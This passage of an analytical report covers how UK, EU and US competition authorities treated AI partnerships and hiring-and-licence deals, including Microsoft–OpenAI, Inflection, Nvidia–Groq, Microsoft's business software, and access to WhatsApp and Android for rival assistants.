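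- On intellectual property, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. The CMA found that in early 2023 OpenAI had approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and that this collaboration did not go ahead. On the other hand, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

The published text leaves out many details, so outsiders cannot fully check how the CMA weighed them. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The two companies were renegotiating their terms around that time, so OpenAI may have had an interest in making Microsoft look powerful.

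The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Control had therefore not changed, so there was no merger to review and the CMA had no jurisdiction. It did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its decision was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise" from how the partnership operated.

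Critics objected to how long the decision took and when it came. The CMA had taken almost 15 months to decide that it could not carry out a full investigation. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, had replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Foxglove, a campaign group, complained that the CMA had delayed the case for more than a year and then dropped it within weeks of Gurr's arrival.

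Nobody has published evidence that ministers influenced this case, although the sequence looks bad. The timing also has another explanation, since the companies changed their computing agreement in the same month that the CMA changed its chair, and the CMA relied on the new agreement in its reasoning. The delay was a problem for a different reason. The CMA was assessing the partnership as it stood on the day of the decision, so the longer it took, the more time the companies had to loosen the terms that might have counted against them. Looser terms were good for OpenAI's independence, whatever the motive, but the change also meant that nobody ever ruled on the stricter terms of 2023.

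### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A hiring-and-licence deal can give a large firm most of what it would get from a takeover. The firm recruits a start-up's founders and much of its staff, and pays to license its technology. The start-up can pass that money to its investors, giving them a return similar to what a sale would bring. The start-up still exists, but it has lost most of the people who made it a competitor.

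In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and reportedly paid the company $650 million, most of it as a licence fee. Inflection had developed its own foundation models and a chatbot called Pi. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. The FTC staff report mentions two other deals that brought a start-up's chief executive to a cloud company: Amazon's with Adept in June 2024 and Google's with Character.AI in August 2024. Google's reportedly cost $2.7 billion. Nvidia later made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq.

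In September 2024, the CMA decided that the Inflection deal was a merger it could review, because a team and its know-how, together with the licence, could amount to a business. It then approved the deal at the first stage because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of chatbot use in the UK and had struggled to keep its users.

That decision helped the authorities by establishing that a firm cannot avoid UK merger control simply by taking over a business without buying the company itself. It was less helpful for stopping firms from neutralising rivals early, which the CMA had warned about that April, because a young start-up will usually look like a weak competitor when judged by its figures.

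The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but could not review it. Inflection was too small to meet the EU's turnover thresholds, so seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that the Commission cannot accept such requests from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter later that month.

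### The other partnerships

The CMA's remaining reviews also ended without a finding on competition. In May 2024 it decided that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral, a French model developer in which it had made a small investment. That November it reached the same conclusion about Alphabet's influence over Anthropic. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small.

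In June 2024, before the joint statement, Vestager announced the Commission's view that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control over OpenAI, so the EU's merger rules did not apply. The Commission would continue to ask about the exclusivity clauses, which it could examine under its conduct rules. EU merger control requires "decisive influence", a higher bar than the UK's "material influence", so the Commission had even less room than the CMA to review such partnerships.

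The signatories had promised to check whether partnerships were getting around merger control, and they mostly found that the deals fell outside it. These findings are a poor test of the third risk, because a review that ends at jurisdiction does not assess whether the deal harms competition.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI terms in late 2026

The companies have since removed most of the exclusivity that worried the CMA. In January 2025, Microsoft still had exclusive rights over OpenAI's API and expected the contract to run through 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). It announced a new agreement that October (Microsoft, 2025) and a further amendment, apparently the latest, on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Several of the October terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

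| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Sales through other clouds | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
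| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI; extended to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | In both directions | OpenAI's payments continue until a panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |

Under the cap, OpenAI will still pay Microsoft at a rate of 20 per cent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Microsoft also remains a major shareholder. It held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, although later funding may have changed that percentage.

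These changes weaken the CMA's main concern, that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from competing cloud companies and software makers. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses even before the April amendment. No authority ordered the changes or the deals. OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier could easily provide, and by then it had other investors and enough bargaining power to get better terms.

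Microsoft also has to be careful about threatening OpenAI, because it now earns so much from it. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That is well above the $13.75 billion it had reportedly invested by late 2024, although revenue is not profit and much of OpenAI's money now comes from elsewhere. In the following quarter the figure was $10 billion, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

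But the new terms also support some of the original concern. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to loosen the restrictions, and the last of the API exclusivity ended in April 2026, almost seven years after the partnership began. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including in software that competes with OpenAI's own. The $250 billion Azure commitment will keep OpenAI a very large Microsoft customer, even if it also uses other cloud providers.

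The partnership may also have reduced competition from Microsoft itself. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently or with other partners, which implies that it had previously accepted some limit on doing so. FTC staff had also found that executives at one of the three cloud companies agreed it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. Caffarra had warned that investors might slow their own efforts in this way. Outsiders cannot tell how much competition was lost, and the CMA never had to estimate it because it had no jurisdiction.

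## The Microsoft and Nvidia investigations and action on distribution, to December 2026

Three of the statement's four signatories left office within six months of publishing it. Margrethe Vestager's term at the European Commission ended in November 2024, Jonathan Kanter left the DOJ in December, and Andrew Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as FTC chair in January 2025. Sarah Cardell was still chief executive of the CMA in October 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

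The statement is still online, and the British government still lists it as guidance. The Justice Department now marks its press release about the statement as archived content that "may be outdated". That label is not a withdrawal, and the department has put it on many other older press releases. The four authorities do not appear to have issued a second joint statement. The closest thing to one is a communiqué on AI and competition that the G7 competition authorities, a larger group, agreed in Rome in October 2024.

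### The FTC's investigation of Microsoft

When the US agencies divided up the AI companies in June 2024, the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. Its investigation of Microsoft covered much more than their partnership. In late 2024 the FTC sent Microsoft a civil investigative demand, a binding order to supply documents and answers, which Khan personally approved. FTC staff had by then spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners, so the interviews must have begun well before the joint statement.

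The evidence that this investigation exists is unusually good for a confidential matter. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy of the demand, and *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) describes it in some detail. Microsoft also confirmed to the news organisation ProPublica that it had received the document, and complained that it was "broad, wide ranging". The FTC's view of the answers is much less clear, because nearly all accounts of it come from unnamed people.

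Most of the questions concerned software licensing. Competitors complain that Microsoft's terms make Windows, Office and other products harder, more expensive or sometimes impossible to use on a rival's cloud. If a hospital depends on Windows software that costs more to license on Amazon's servers than on Microsoft's, it may choose Microsoft's cloud even where Amazon's is otherwise cheaper or better. AI developers and their customers rent from the same clouds, so an advantage in ordinary business software can carry over into AI.

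About a third of the questions dealt directly with AI. The FTC asked what Microsoft had spent on training models and obtaining data since 2016. It also asked how much Microsoft had struggled to find enough computing power for its customers, and whether profits from its other businesses gave it an advantage over other AI companies.

These questions stemmed from a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. Records going back to 2016, three years before the first investment, would help test this by showing what Microsoft was building at the time. But the suspicion is hard to prove. As Nylen and colleagues reported, Microsoft's AI projects were scattered across several divisions, had disappointed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and seemed to be falling behind Google's. If they were going to fail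 anyway, customers lost little when Microsoft stopped them. The FTC would need evidence that at least one of them had a realistic chance of becoming a serious rival to OpenAI's models.

The FTC was also looking at whether Microsoft had structured the OpenAI investment as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. Microsoft had not notified competition authorities of the investment in advance. Unlike the CMA, the US agencies can challenge a deal years after it closes, but late challenges are difficult. The FTC lost its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp more than a decade earlier, and has appealed.

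ProPublica described an earlier example of the bundling that interested the FTC. After a series of serious cyberattacks, Microsoft offered US government departments a free trial of its more advanced security products, along with consultants to install them. Many departments accepted, and began paying when the trial ended. Former sales leaders told ProPublica they had known the upgrades would effectively lock customers in. Microsoft displaced some existing security suppliers and took business from rival cloud providers. Microsoft said its only aim had been to meet an urgent government request for better security. A company could introduce an AI assistant to its customers in the same way, although this case did not involve generative AI.

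The investigation continued under Ferguson, who had dissented from part of the FTC's staff report on AI partnerships but called the technology sector his highest priority for investigation. In early 2025 FTC staff were still meeting companies, and had asked at least one of them for documents it had given to other regulators. By February 2026 the FTC had sent civil investigative demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It asked them about licensing, and about how Microsoft builds AI, security and identity software into products such as Windows and Office. (Identity software checks who is allowed to log in.)

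The demands to competitors matter because the FTC can't show exclusion with Microsoft's documents alone. It also needs to know whether rivals lost customers and, if so, whether that was because of the licence terms or because their products were worse. The bundling questions resemble the DOJ's late-1990s case against Microsoft for building its Internet Explorer browser into Windows to weaken a competitor, Netscape.

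Microsoft says that some of its products do not work fully on other clouds because the underlying technology differs. It has loosened some licence terms, particularly for smaller European cloud companies, and made an agreement with a group that represents them. Hacks of its products have also put pressure on it to include stronger security as standard. That is a reasonable argument for including stronger security, but it does little to justify including an AI assistant.

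The FTC had made no final decision as of February 2026, the latest point that press reports cover. Investigations of this size can take years and often end without a case. Neither Bloomberg nor ProPublica links this one to the joint statement.

### Nvidia and the Groq deal

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the DOJ had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies, because it was concerned that Nvidia made switching to other suppliers difficult and penalised customers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena, and said it was happy to answer regulators' questions. Both accounts could be true if the DOJ sent a civil investigative demand, which people often call a subpoena although it is technically a different document. The DOJ has not publicly accused Nvidia of either practice.

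On 9 September 2026 the New York Times reported a second line of inquiry, into whether Nvidia had structured a deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia had announced in December 2025 that it would license Groq's technology and hire several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The DOJ reportedly opened the investigation shortly after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. These claims come from two unnamed people, as relayed in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia's spokesperson did not confirm or deny the investigation in the comment that Reuters quoted.

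The price of Nvidia's deal with Groq is uncertain. Reuters put it at $17 billion, while ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026), a Russian report on the same investigation, gave $20 billion. Either figure is very large for a deal in which Nvidia did not buy Groq.

Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can license the same technology to others. The US duty to notify applies to purchases of shares or assets, and the agencies generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase because the buyer gets the sole right to use the technology. A non-exclusive licence normally needs no notification, and neither does hiring people. However, an anti-evasion rule lets the agencies disregard a structure that the parties chose in order to avoid notifying.

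The DOJ would therefore have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger even though it was not one on paper (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). It would probably want evidence of the deal's substance, such as how many of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia and whether anybody else could realistically use the licence to build a competing chip. It would probably also want evidence of purpose, mostly from emails and board papers on why the companies chose a licence over a purchase. A company can have ordinary reasons for that choice, such as not wanting to take on the start-up's debts, leases or customer contracts.

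Nvidia called Groq's story an example of the American system "working as designed" to promote innovation and reward entrepreneurs. That defends the deal's outcome but not its structure. Stanciuc set out the more obvious legal defence, that the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists, and its engineers are free to work where they like. Those facts would all help Nvidia, but Groq could still be a much weaker competitor than before.

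Even if the DOJ proved that the companies should have notified the deal, it would still have to bring a merger case under the Clayton Act to show that the deal harmed competition. Nvidia's position in AI chips would help that case, but Groq's small size would weaken it, as Inflection's small size weakened the case against Microsoft's deal, which the CMA approved.

According to the Times, the DOJ could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. Unwinding it would be difficult partly because a court cannot send engineers back to Groq or undo the sharing of what they know with colleagues, and cancelling the licence would not rebuild Groq's team.

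A fine would probably be small. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is a little over $50,000 a day for each company. About 260 days passed between the announcement and the Times report, so the maximum by then was roughly $13 million each, less than 0.1 per cent of the lower reported price and too little to deter Nvidia. A precedent that large hiring-and-licence deals need notification would be more valuable, because the agencies could then examine the next one before it closes. Britain has had a similar precedent since the CMA's Inflection decision in 2024.

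This investigation fits the June 2024 split, which gave the DOJ responsibility for investigating Nvidia, and concerns the kind of deal the signatories had promised to examine. But neither Reuters nor Stanciuc connects the investigation with the joint statement.

### Microsoft's business software in the UK

The CMA has gone further in public on distribution, using its strategic market status powers, which took effect in January 2025, after Cardell signed the statement. To designate a firm, the CMA must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can fine a designated firm for breaking its conduct requirements, but designation does not imply wrongdoing.

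On 14 May 2026 the CMA began investigating whether to designate Microsoft in business software. It collected evidence from Microsoft and its competitors, and commissioned research on how British customers buy software and whether they can switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). One respondent, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026), said that some Microsoft licences include the Copilot Chat assistant for free. The provider may well compete with Copilot and so have an interest in the result, but Microsoft's website lists the licences that include the assistant.

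Including an AI assistant in an office suite can make it harder for rivals to sell theirs. In a hypothetical example, an employer pays Microsoft £25 a month per employee for a suite with an assistant, while a rival sells a better assistant for £15. The employer saves nothing by not using the included assistant, so the rival's has to be worth £15 a month more than one that already seems free. If Microsoft sold the suite for £10 and the assistant separately for £15, the rival's would only have to be better at the same price. But the bundle may be good value for customers who want both, and an assistant that works closely with people's documents and email may be more useful.

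The CMA proposed to designate Microsoft on 16 October 2026. The proposal covers five types of software: operating systems for personal computers, office suites, security software, server operating systems and relational databases (which store business records in linked tables). The CMA thought that Microsoft had a strong position in each because customers face barriers when they try to switch. Some barriers are commercial, such as bundling, and others come from how closely Microsoft's products work together.

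AI assistants are not one of the five, but the CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. These concerns are close to the signatories' own, but the CMA has not yet found that Microsoft's power in business software extends to AI. Microsoft disagreed with the proposal. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) quotes the company as saying that all its products, including Copilot, were "open and interoperable" and that customers could use them alongside competing services.

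The consultation has closed. The CMA added responses to its page on 2 December and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). If designated, Microsoft will be the third company with strategic market status, after Google and Apple. The CMA's October 2025 designation of Google in search included the AI answers on Google's search page but not the separate Gemini assistant.

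Official records show what stage the CMA's Microsoft case has reached, but not the stage of the two American investigations. The CMA does not mention the joint statement on its case page. It presents the case as part of a package on business software and cloud services that it announced on 31 March 2026.

That package was less forceful on cloud computing. The CMA chose not to open similar investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which the law firm Macfarlanes called a "surprise move". Macfarlanes also asked whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers (*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). The CMA instead accepted changes the two companies had announced themselves. Voluntary changes can arrive sooner than imposed ones, but the CMA cannot fine anyone for doing too little. By October the CMA thought the companies could do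 more, and on 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about login controls and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Both affect how much work it takes to move from one cloud to another.

In a separate consumer case, the CMA was investigating in July 2026 whether Microsoft had misled Microsoft 365 customers when it added Copilot and raised the price. The concern was that a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot was hard to find (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The CMA does not have to prove market power, only that Microsoft misled people. The case may still help competitors, since customers who can easily refuse the bundled assistant are more likely to consider another one.

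### Access to WhatsApp and Android in the EU

The European Commission has acted on distribution under its conduct rules and the Digital Markets Act. It announced these cases but did not present them as results of the joint statement.

On 4 December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation of Meta under the conduct rules. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that AI companies could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots on it. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions, and Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. In February 2026 the Commission gave its preliminary view that Meta had probably broken the rules, and said it intended to impose interim measures to keep WhatsApp open to competing assistants during the investigation. The Commission rarely uses interim measures, but they are one of the few ways a competition authority can act on conduct before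 a market has settled, which the signatories had said they wanted to do.

Meta argued that chatbots strained a system it had not designed for them, and that people could reach other assistants through app stores and websites. The second point is fair, because ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without depending on WhatsApp. The Commission's case is stronger for smaller developers, because most people will never look for their products.

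The other case concerns Google. On 27 January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must comply with two duties under the Digital Markets Act. The first is to give competing AI services the same access to Android phone features as Google's Gemini. An assistant that cannot respond to a voice command or work with other apps is at a disadvantage, however good its model is. The second is to share search data with competitors, and the Commission wanted to settle whether chatbot providers qualify to receive it.

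In this procedure, the Commission tells Google what the law requires without accusing it of wrongdoing. The six-month target put the deadline in late July 2026. Google warned that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The signatories had promised to examine such claims closely, and the Commission has to decide feature by feature which of them are true.

### The FTC's consumer inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

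In September 2026 the FTC turned to OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer protection rather than competition. It announced an inquiry into the risks AI companies pose to consumers, following reports of AI systems acting out of control (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. By contrast, the FTC has not confirmed most of what the public knows about its Microsoft investigation.

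The FTC enforces both consumer protection and competition law under the FTC Act, so the two are easy to confuse. A consumer protection case concerns unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, which can occur even when a company has many strong competitors. The FTC does not need to show that OpenAI or Anthropic has market power, and a finding against either would not help determine whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google controls it. The inquiry could hurt newer developers if it led to expensive safety requirements that large companies can more easily afford.
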